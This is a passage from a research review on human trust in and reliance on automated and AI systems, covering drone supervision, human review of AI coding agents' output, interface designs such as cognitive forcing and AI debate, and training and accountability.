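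Designers have tried to keep distrust from spreading by making systems easier to tell apart. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports an experiment in which 82 students used a simulated smart home that controlled the lights in four rooms. All four components worked perfectly at first, then one became only 60% reliable. Trust changed for all four components when a single voice assistant ran every room, but fell only for the faulty one when each room had an assistant with its own name and voice.

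Whether the system had one voice or four, though, participants used only the faulty component less. Those who said they had lost trust in the other components kept using them. Visual differences may be less effective than voices at stopping distrust from spreading. Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with four drones in which distrust spread even when the drones differed in colour, wing shape and size.

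Experience may also keep operators from losing trust in reliable systems when another system makes errors. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each flew six simulated missions with four uncrewed aircraft. One aircraft made errors in four of the missions, but the pilots' trust in the reliable ones did not fall significantly. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also had no comparison group of novices, so the result could be due to the simulator's realism rather than the pilots' experience.

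Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, found that when people supervised two drones and a collision-avoidance aid at once, a drone with low reliability reduced both their trust in a perfectly reliable drone and their use of it.

### When an AI's errors on one task affect another

A single AI system can also be better at some tasks than others. If a chatbot is excellent at translation but poor at arithmetic, a sensible user would still delegate translation to it.

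*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether people keep such judgements separate. Its 611 online participants predicted how much water two fictional crops needed, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, participants learned that wind mattered most and temperature could be ignored. They received no such hint for the hard crop.

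Participants first saw the AI's record over 20 simulated rounds, then made 10 practice predictions with feedback. In the 10 rounds that counted towards their pay, they made their own prediction for each crop and chose whether to use the AI's prediction instead, without seeing it.

For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it was just as good on the easy crop but made large errors on the hard one. Those errors were irrelevant to the easy crop, yet they made people delegate it less often. The experiment compared the groups in two settings, which differed in how much luck affected the crops' water needs:

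| Random variation in water needs | AI good at both crops | AI poor at the hard crop |
|---|---|---|
| Small and constant | 46% delegated the easy crop | 35% |
| Rare but large | 52% | 41% |

Each comparison alone is only moderately strong evidence (p = 0.034 and p = 0.038), but the two involved different people and both showed a drop of 11 percentage points. The drop probably made people less accurate, because the AI's predictions for the easy crop were off by about 3 units on average, while participants' own predictions were off by 8 to 9.

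When variation was rare but large, the AI's errors on the hard crop did not reliably change people's estimates of its accuracy on the easy crop, but they did make people rate the AI as less reliable and trustworthy in general. This suggests that participants responded to an overall impression of the AI, even though they had separate records for the two crops.

When the AI was poor at the easy crop, people could become more willing to give it the hard one, which system-wide trust does not explain. This might be a contrast effect, in which someone who sees an AI fail at one job and succeed at another comes to think of it as a specialist.

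Task similarity may also affect the direction in which trust spreads. *Multi-device trust transfer* describes an earlier finding that the trust a robot earned on one task carried over to the next, more strongly when the tasks were similar.

### How many systems can one person supervise?

An operator who trusts every system exactly as much as it deserves can still run out of time to check them. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed fan-out as a measure of how many robots one person can control:

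Fan-out = time a system can be left alone ÷ time it needs attention + 1

If a drone can fly for 8 minutes on its own and then needs 2 minutes of attention, its fan-out is 8/2 + 1 = 5. The operator can attend to four other drones while the first flies alone, and the "+ 1" counts the first drone.

The formula assumes that only one drone needs help at a time. In practice, two may need help at once, and one has to wait. The table gives results from a standard queueing model in which both times vary randomly around the same averages of 8 and 2 minutes.

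| Drones | Average wait for attention | Share of time the operator is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 minutes | 55% |
| 4 | 1.6 minutes | 69% |
| 5 | 2.5 minutes | 80% |

When one operator supervises five drones, each drone waits longer for her attention than she then spends on it, even though she is idle a fifth of the time. Several drones sometimes need her at once, and she can't use her idle time in advance to help them. Whether the wait matters depends on the job. A drone that can circle until she responds loses only time, but one flying toward a mountain may crash before she does.

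Returning to a drone also takes time, because the operator has to remember what it was doing and find out what has changed. If this takes a minute, each drone needs 3 minutes of her attention instead of 2, and the fan-out drops to 8/3 + 1 ≈ 3.7, or three whole drones.

Another delay occurs when a drone needs help and the operator hasn't noticed. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell included this loss of awareness in a simulation published in 2008, along with queues and the time operators need to reorient. Waiting reduced the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%, mostly because of lost awareness. Even in a highly automated system where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, lost awareness reduced the predicted number by 36%.

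Fan-out therefore depends on reliance in the narrow sense, because the formula counts a silent drone as needing nothing. An operator who wants to catch problems the drones don't report must also spend time checking silent drones, which lowers the number she can supervise.

### Reviewing the work of coding agents

Software developers now face a similar problem when they assign work to several AI coding agents. If an agent works for 30 minutes on a change that takes 10 minutes to review, one developer can keep four agents busy and review six changes an hour. If the agents become three times as fast, she can keep only two busy, and she still reviews six changes an hour. To approve more, she has to review faster or approve some changes without reading them.

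He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied how one mid-sized software company responded to this pressure. They analysed the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, including 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges them). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

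Average monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
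|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't show how much the volume grew. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. Humans commented on about 65 of those 310, up from 39, and about 99 had no human review, up from 11. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong, but the typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

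Reviewers seem to have been at least as careful with AI-written code as with other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 announcement, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

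He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, though they had only rough measures of it. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers accept, fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests.

Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate is a good measure of whether reviewers were still catching mistakes. The merge rate can stay high because the code is good or because reviewers approve nearly everything, and it can fall because the code is worse or the reviewers are stricter. The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happens after the merge, but developers revert a change only when they notice a problem and decide to undo it. They often fix a bug with a new change instead, and some bugs take months to appear. A sharp rise in reverts would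 have been a warning, but the rate could stay flat even if the code had hidden defects or was becoming harder to maintain.

Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether this was because AI-written code contained more bugs or because developers finally had time to fix old ones. As a partial check, they looked at the one or two weeks after developers had an AI-written change merged. In that time, the developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

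The growth in automated review makes quality even harder to judge. AI reviewers can catch errors that a hurried person would miss, but they may also overlook the same kinds of errors as the AI that wrote the code.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent had written it. Both results can be true if a few busy projects often skip review, because the second figure weights every project equally. Among projects that skipped reviews, agents' work went unreviewed at a rate of 69% for tests and 25% for bug fixes, which suggests that developers save their attention for riskier changes.

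Quick approval is also an unreliable sign of carelessness. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), developers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, but pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments than people's did.

None of these studies measured how review changes as one developer runs more agents. The closest evidence comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined public code from 224 organisations. It calls some contributors "fleet operators", a name that suggests they run many agents. By the end of the study period, someone else reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, compared with about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI.

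Most of the 50-point gap between fleet operators and everyone else may have little to do with supervising agents. The same category of contributors already had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before the study detected any AI-written pull requests. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, the rate later fell to a median of about 40%. That 10-point fall is a better guide than the gap to what changed as agents spread.

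## Which interface designs reduce over-reliance and errors of combination?

People often accept an AI's output without checking it because checking takes effort and the output is usually right. Designers have tried to change this by making people think before they accept an answer, or by giving them better reasons to reject one. Most experiments on these designs used a single AI adviser, so their results may not apply to people using several AI systems together.

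A design that makes people more sceptical of an AI prevents some errors but causes others, because people also reject some of its right answers. The more accurate the AI is, the more opportunities they have to do this.

### Answering before seeing the advice

People who see advice first may anchor on it, meaning they start from the advice and adjust too little. An interface can prevent this by hiding the advice until they have given their own answer.

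In the last of three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. For some pairs, people saw the AI's answer with the photographs. For others, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, in which case they could change their own.

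People handled these contradictions well. They switched in 59% of the cases where the AI was right and only 16% of those where it was wrong, so they were far more selective than participants who faced panels in the income task. But the published percentages imply a surprising pattern in their final answers:

| Final answers | Advice shown at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a wrong AI | 73 of 258 (28%) | 97 of 258 (38%) |
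| Contradicted a right AI | 192 of 3,182 (6%) | 138 of 3,182 (4%) |
| Right overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in overall accuracy is not statistically significant. This table suggests the opposite of Kokje and colleagues' conclusion that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. They count over-reliance only when people saw wrong advice and accepted it, and by that measure it fell from 2.1% of all decisions to 0.9%. But in 66 of the 97 cases, the person's first answer already matched the AI's wrong verdict, so the interface showed nothing and the error went uncorrected. Only nine pairs of faces had a wrong verdict, so other faces might give a different result.

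Kokje and colleagues suggest delayed advice where mistakes have serious consequences, as at passport control, and immediate advice where saving time matters more. In a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi (2025) also found that the two formats improved people's performance by similar amounts and led to similar reliance on the AI.

In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, people who answered first still gave up most of their right answers when the panel unanimously contradicted them. No group saw the panel first, so answering first may still have helped a little. On numerical questions, answering first also leads people to give their own estimate too much weight.

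### Cognitive forcing

Having people answer before they see the AI's output is a mild form of cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals work through checklists or have to consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient on 75% of the questions. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three forcing designs withheld the same information until people had answered, waited 30 seconds or pressed a button,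 depending on the design.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to copy a wrong ingredient from the AI, but they still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. On the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

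Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also made less use of good advice. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. If these effects stayed the same, forcing would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 80% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by two to three percentage points.

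Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence is mainly a correlation in which participants who trusted or liked a design more did worse when the AI was wrong, but average ratings of trust and preference did not differ reliably between the forcing designs and those that gave advice immediately.

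The benefit may also depend on the user. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the full decision from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a reliable change. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the choice of ingredient alone.

Later tests of advice on request have been less encouraging. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's verdict, and did so for 27% of the pairs. When they didn't ask, they avoided the AI's errors but also missed its correct answers, so overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice appeared automatically. Offering second opinions on request had no reliable benefit for film reviews either.

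One proposal for panels of AI advisers is to add a forcing step only after a unanimous vote, when people are most likely to give up their own answer. The interface might ask the user for a reason why they could all be wrong. This could easily backfire, because unanimous votes are also the most likely to be right.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the AI's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The estimate is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

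Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as cat or truck. After giving a first answer, each person saw advice from one of three versions of an AI: one less accurate than the average person, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Some saw only the AI's top answer, while others saw every category it rated plausible, with darker green showing higher confidence.

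The display raised the odds of a right final answer by 14% with the best version of the AI and cut them by 23% with the worst. For someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, accuracy would rise to 82% or fall to about 75%. The display also made people change their first answer more often with the worst version and less often with the best.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst version misled people because its confidence was poorly calibrated. But that version was also less accurate, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The display also showed the AI's second and third choices, which may have affected people whether or not they paid attention to the shading.

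Other displays have shown no clear benefit. In the meal experiment, one of the two ordinary designs added the AI's confidence when that confidence was low, but people did no better than with the explanation alone. Kokje and colleagues let 77 people request the AI's score for how similar two faces were. People requested it more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right (20% of pairs against 12%), which suggests they had some sense of its errors. However, those who requested the score tended to reject the AI's verdict even when it was right, and overall accuracy did not improve.

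Poor calibration could lead someone comparing AI systems to choose the answer that is less likely to be right. Suppose system A gives an answer with 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time at that confidence level. System B gives the opposite answer with 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds favour B by 9 to 7, or about 56% to 44%. A user who follows the more confident system would still choose A. To prevent this, a designer could replace each system's stated confidence with its past accuracy at that confidence level, though this is still only a proposal for panels of AI systems.

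### Explanations and sources

An explanation should help people find an AI's errors, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2024 experiment that compared two kinds of explanation. 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI. "Local" explanations drew a box around the area that led to the AI's diagnosis, while "global" explanations showed similar images from earlier cases.

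| Doctors' accuracy | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Neither kind of explanation protected doctors from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, so were about three-quarters of their diagnoses. The gap between 23.6% and 26.1% is small, and RSNA doesn't report whether it was statistically significant. If the figures are taken at face value, local explanations are better for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time, because they raise doctors' accuracy three times as much when the AI is right as they lower it when the AI is wrong.

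Doctors also spent less time considering the advice when they saw a box. This is useful if the extra time was wasted, but accepting advice quickly is risky when the AI points to the wrong place. RSNA gives no accuracy figures for doctors working without AI, so we can't tell from its data how many of the errors the advice caused.

In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' 2025 experiment on language models, written explanations likewise made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources let readers check an answer against something other than the AI's own text, though a long list of references could also make an answer look better supported than it is.

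Their participants saw answers from only one model. A person using several models could also use sources to check whether the answers rest on the same evidence. Two chatbots that cite the same web page have given her one piece of evidence twice, but she can notice this only if the interface displays the sources and she compares them.

### Showing how several answers relate

Besides placing a panel's answers side by side, an interface can summarise the vote, for example as "3 of 3 systems answer 'above'". This saves the user from counting, but a bare tally may increase over-reliance on consensus. Mishra and colleagues found that people caught fewer errors when they could see that an AI's component verdicts agreed.

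A more informative summary would show how often the majority was right in past votes with the same split. In the earlier model of advisers with an error correlation of 0.4, it would show 78% after a 3–0 vote and 70% after a 2–1 vote. These figures account for shared errors, so the user doesn't have to estimate how closely related the systems are. They could also help an undecided user weigh the chance of being right against the harm a mistake would do. This proposal requires a record of similar questions with known answers.

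A summary can also hide the most useful answer. In the logic puzzle about Keira and Clarissa, a tally would have favoured the wrong name by eight to two and hidden the reasoning that exposes the mistake. Showing the strongest argument for the minority answer beside the tally would therefore be safer.

For numerical estimates, the summary could show the median and the range. Yaniv and Milyavsky's participants would have been more accurate if they had adopted the median of their own estimate and the advice, which suggests that showing it could reduce errors in averaging. But people might treat the median as one more opinion and stay close to their own estimate, so this too is a proposal.

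A second kind of interface would warn users that some answers share a source. Experiments on human reasoning give mixed support for this. Yousif, Aboody and Keil told people to count only independent support, but the instruction did not work. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, drawing people's attention to the overlap and to the original information had a large effect on their estimates.

The difference may depend on how much the warning leaves the reader to work out. With a label such as "these systems may share training data", the reader still has to decide how much to discount their agreement. An interface could instead group the related answers. If three copies of one model answer "above" and an unrelated model answers "below", the interface would show one group on each side instead of a 3–1 vote.

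However, grouping systems by company or model name would miss some overlap, such as that between the Google and Writer models described earlier. Grouping them by how often they make the same mistakes would be better, where data exist. Like the vote summary, grouping is a proposal for AI panels.

An interface can also mark the exact claims on which answers differ. Suppose two chatbots each write 300 words on how to take a medicine and agree on everything except the dose, which one gives as 5 mg and the other as 10 mg. Marking the two doses shows the user what to check in the leaflet and makes her less likely to choose an answer because it reads better.

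Swoopes and colleagues' coloured responses and the *LLMartini* interface apply parts of this idea, but the small experiments that tested them did not show that people became better at spotting errors.

Marking where two chatbots' answers differ could make shared errors harder to find. If both chatbots omit a dangerous interaction with another drug, the interface has nothing to mark, and the user may assume that the unmarked text is safe. The breast-screening readers may have made a similar mistake when the AI left a cancer unmarked.

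### An AI that argues against the majority

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred answer whether or not it is wrong. Several research teams have given this job to a language model. The instructions in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) are typical. When a group is choosing between job applicants, the model must identify the applicant the group currently favours, select a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words, without inventing facts about either applicant.

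In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested four versions of a devil's advocate played by a language model in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Groups made decisions with a recommendation from one AI. Two versions argued against that recommendation and two against the group's majority view, and only one of each pair could hold a conversation. The evidence of more appropriate reliance came from the versions that opposed the AI's recommendation. The devil's advocate usually added little to people's workload.

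The majority in this experiment were people, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a devil's advocate opposes several AI systems that agree. It does suggest that the devil's advocate should challenge the AI's answer rather than the opinions of the people discussing it.

An AI devil's advocate can also make it easier to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior group member felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants thought the AI had only a subtle influence on the outcome, and another junior member saw little point in making the extra effort if the decision would be the same.

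A devil's advocate always objects, so its objections alone don't show when the majority is wrong. Its value therefore depends on whether people can judge its arguments. Suppose a unanimous panel is right on 78 of 100 questions, and a user would normally follow it every time. If the devil's advocate persuades her to abandon 10% of the right answers, she loses about 8. To make up for that, it has to persuade her to abandon more than a third of the 22 wrong ones.

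People who are unsure may not be selective enough about which AI arguments they accept. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models argued for true or false claims. When people had little confidence in their own answers, the models were equally persuasive for either kind of claim. Arguments for false claims were relatively less successful against people who were confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor guide to whether people were right, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

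### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

In the simplest version, each system is given one of two possible answers to defend. Both write opening arguments at the same time, then read and respond to each other's, usually for three rounds in total. The judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer. Researchers often compare this with a single advocate, which argues for one answer and is assigned the correct one half the time.

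| Experiment | Unaided, debate group | After debate | Unaided, single-advocate group | After a single advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (2024), hidden stories | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues (2025), COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest improvement. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI systems could read. The interface checked each quotation against the story and marked whether it was genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, the system with the wrong answer could invent a story that supports its answer. The 60% in the table appears twice because it is a separate measure of how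 well people did without any help.

The 21 judges had first passed a training and selection process, so the result may not apply as well to ordinary users. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy. When a judge chose wrongly, the most common reason was that the system defending the right answer had argued weakly, often because it chose poor quotations.

Debate also helped these judges recognise when they didn't know. In debates without questions, they were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. A user who can leave a question open could act on the confident verdicts and look for more evidence on the rest.

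*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied topics on which people already had opinions. Thirty-four people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged whether specific claims were true or false. The debaters and the single advocates were all GPT-4o and could cite reference material.

A single advocate often misled people. After it contradicted their first answer, they switched from 75% of wrong answers but kept only 49% of right ones. Debate mainly reduced over-reliance. People who began with low confidence abandoned 12% of their right answers after a debate and 41% after hearing a single advocate. The share of wrong answers that people corrected did not differ reliably between the two formats at any level of confidence, so there is no clear evidence that debate changed under-reliance.

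Rahman and colleagues sometimes describe the benefit of debate for people with mainstream views as a 15.2% improvement, which is the difference between that group's final accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after a single advocate (55.9%). Debate raised the group's accuracy by 6.9 points. For sceptics, final accuracy differed by 4.7 points between the two formats, which was not statistically significant. Each session took about 11 minutes, far longer than most people would spend on one chatbot answer.

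Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known subjects such as mirror life. Each judge read one debate, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% after. The rise was statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy would also have moved towards 50% if those who had no idea had simply guessed again. With about 90 judges, 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing.

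Combining several people's verdicts gave better results. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

Debate looks more useful compared with a single advocate, which defends a randomly chosen answer, than it would compared with an ordinary chatbot, which tries to give the right one. A language model that could read the stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment scored 92.5% on similar questions, so people would probably have done at least as well by copying its honest answer as by judging a debate. Debate is most useful when people can't assume that the model's own answer is honest or accurate.

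All three experiments used two copies of the same model. The copies could argue for different answers but lacked the same information, so both might miss a fact that would settle the question. Debate also gives each answer one advocate, even when nine of ten systems agree. This keeps the size of the majority from swaying the user, but it also hides the level of agreement, which may be useful evidence.

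### Matching each design to an error

"Proposal" in the table means that the idea for AI panels rests on evidence from other settings.

| Design | Error it addresses | Evidence | Use with several AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing advice | Over-reliance on consensus | Little effect on accuracy with one AI | Used with panels, but without a comparison group |
| Cognitive forcing after unanimous votes | Over-reliance on consensus | People copied fewer wrong answers from one AI, but overall accuracy did not improve | Proposal |
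| Past accuracy at each level of confidence | Selection bias | Displays of one AI's own confidence helped or harmed, depending on the AI | Proposal |
| Explanations | Selection bias, which they can also worsen | People relied more on one model's answers, right or wrong | Used with panels, but without a comparison group |
| Sources beside each answer | Selection bias | People relied less on one model's wrong answers | Proposal |
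| Vote summary with past accuracy | Over-reliance on consensus; failure to decide | Indirect | Proposal |
| Median and range | Averaging error | The median beat people's own way of combining human advice | Proposal |
| Grouping answers that share a source | Over-reliance on consensus | Drawing attention to overlap helped in a laboratory task | Proposal |
| Marking claims that differ | Selection bias | Small tests, with no measured gain in accuracy | Tried with repeated samples and with different models |
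| AI devil's advocate | Over-reliance on consensus | Some promise when it opposed one AI's recommendation to a group | Proposal |
| Debate | Selection bias; over-reliance on consensus | People did better than with a single advocate, most clearly when they could trust the quotations | Tried with two copies of one model |

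## Do training, feedback and accountability help?

Training, feedback on their results or a duty to justify their decisions might also help people use AI advice better, without any change to the screen. Each has reduced errors in some experiments, but often only one kind of error. Most of the evidence comes from people using a single automated aid.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people check an aid more after they have seen it fail. It analysed results from 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

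The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, about half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults, while for the others it caught all ten. The 100-minute test that followed included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
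| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Seeing the aid miss faults made students watch the system more closely, but it didn't make them check diagnoses more carefully. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups.

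In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse pattern. Trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but checked no more than others while the aid was silent. Both experiments suggest that trainees need to experience each kind of failure they may face.

The groups were very small. The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. By the second missed fault, students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others, so they seem to have learned nearly as much from one failure during the test as they would have from the training. The advantage of training is that the first failure happens where it does no harm. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that failures affect people's later behaviour more than good experiences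 with an aid do.

About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to disprove the diagnosis. This is the strong form of automation bias, and training these students to check more would not have helped.

### Teaching people about automation bias

Skitka tested a simpler approach in a second experiment with the flight simulation, using 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. One third of these crews were told they could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and another third were told they must. The remaining third also had to verify, and were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

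Crews told that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six false directives. The average was 3.31 for those told that they must verify, and 2.59 for those who had learned about the errors. The on-screen prompt made no reliable difference. None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

Skitka reports that training about the errors worked better than either of the other kinds of training. Her averages and standard deviations support this over "can verify" training. But the difference of 0.72 from "must verify" training is too small to be reliable with about 32 crews in each group, so training about the errors may have added little beyond the instruction to verify.

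The review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-trained crews followed 43% of the false directives. But those crews followed about a third fewer than crews with ordinary training, so the lesson could be worthwhile because it takes so little effort.

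In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report on pilot training, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) reviewed attempts to correct other biases. Warning people about a bias was not enough, but training that included feedback on their decisions had some success. Asking people to consider alternatives can also help, but it can backfire if the task is too hard. In one experiment, having people think of two other ways a story could have ended reduced hindsight bias, but having them think of ten increased it. A trainer who wants people to question a unanimous panel of AI systems might therefore ask for only one or two ways it could be wrong.

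Experience does not replace training. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu cite a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on automated systems after the systems had failed.

Courses in AI literacy may have similar limits. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had taken such a course still made less accurate diagnoses when some of the language model's advice contained deliberate errors. The trial doesn't show how much the course helped, because every physician had taken it. To measure that, researchers would have to assign some people to the course at random and give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

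### Two-person crews

In Skitka's experiment, pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, so a second person offered little protection. The results also appeared in a journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

The average miss rate for unannounced events in this experiment was 31%. If two people each missed events independently at that rate, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, and pairs would make about 0.6 omission errors out of six instead of 1.85. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, but it could have missed a small one.

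One reason may be that the co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Another may be social loafing, the tendency to make less effort as part of a group. In an experiment Skitka cites, people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. The two crew members also had the same aid, so if both relied on it to announce events, they would both miss any it failed to announce.

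### Accountability

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify their decisions or performance to someone else. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people are accountable for matters, because someone who has to answer only for speed has a reason to check less.

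*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit. Fifty-two students used an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable to identify targets in simulated combat. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

The results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held some airline pilots accountable in simulated flights, and this had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had held them accountable. Professional pilots may already feel responsible for a flight, in which case an experimenter's instructions would add little. Careful pilots may also both check more and feel more accountable, so the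 correlation doesn't show that feeling accountable made them check more.

Accountability can motivate people to check answers, but it can't help them if they don't know how to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Paying people for accuracy also had a limited effect in the "I don't know" experiments.

The effect of accountability may also depend on whether people have to justify their reasoning or their results. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people held accountable for their accuracy made more accurate forecasts than people held accountable for their reasoning. This finding may not apply to the many users of AI advice who, unlike forecasters, never find out what happened.

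### Showing radiologists their results

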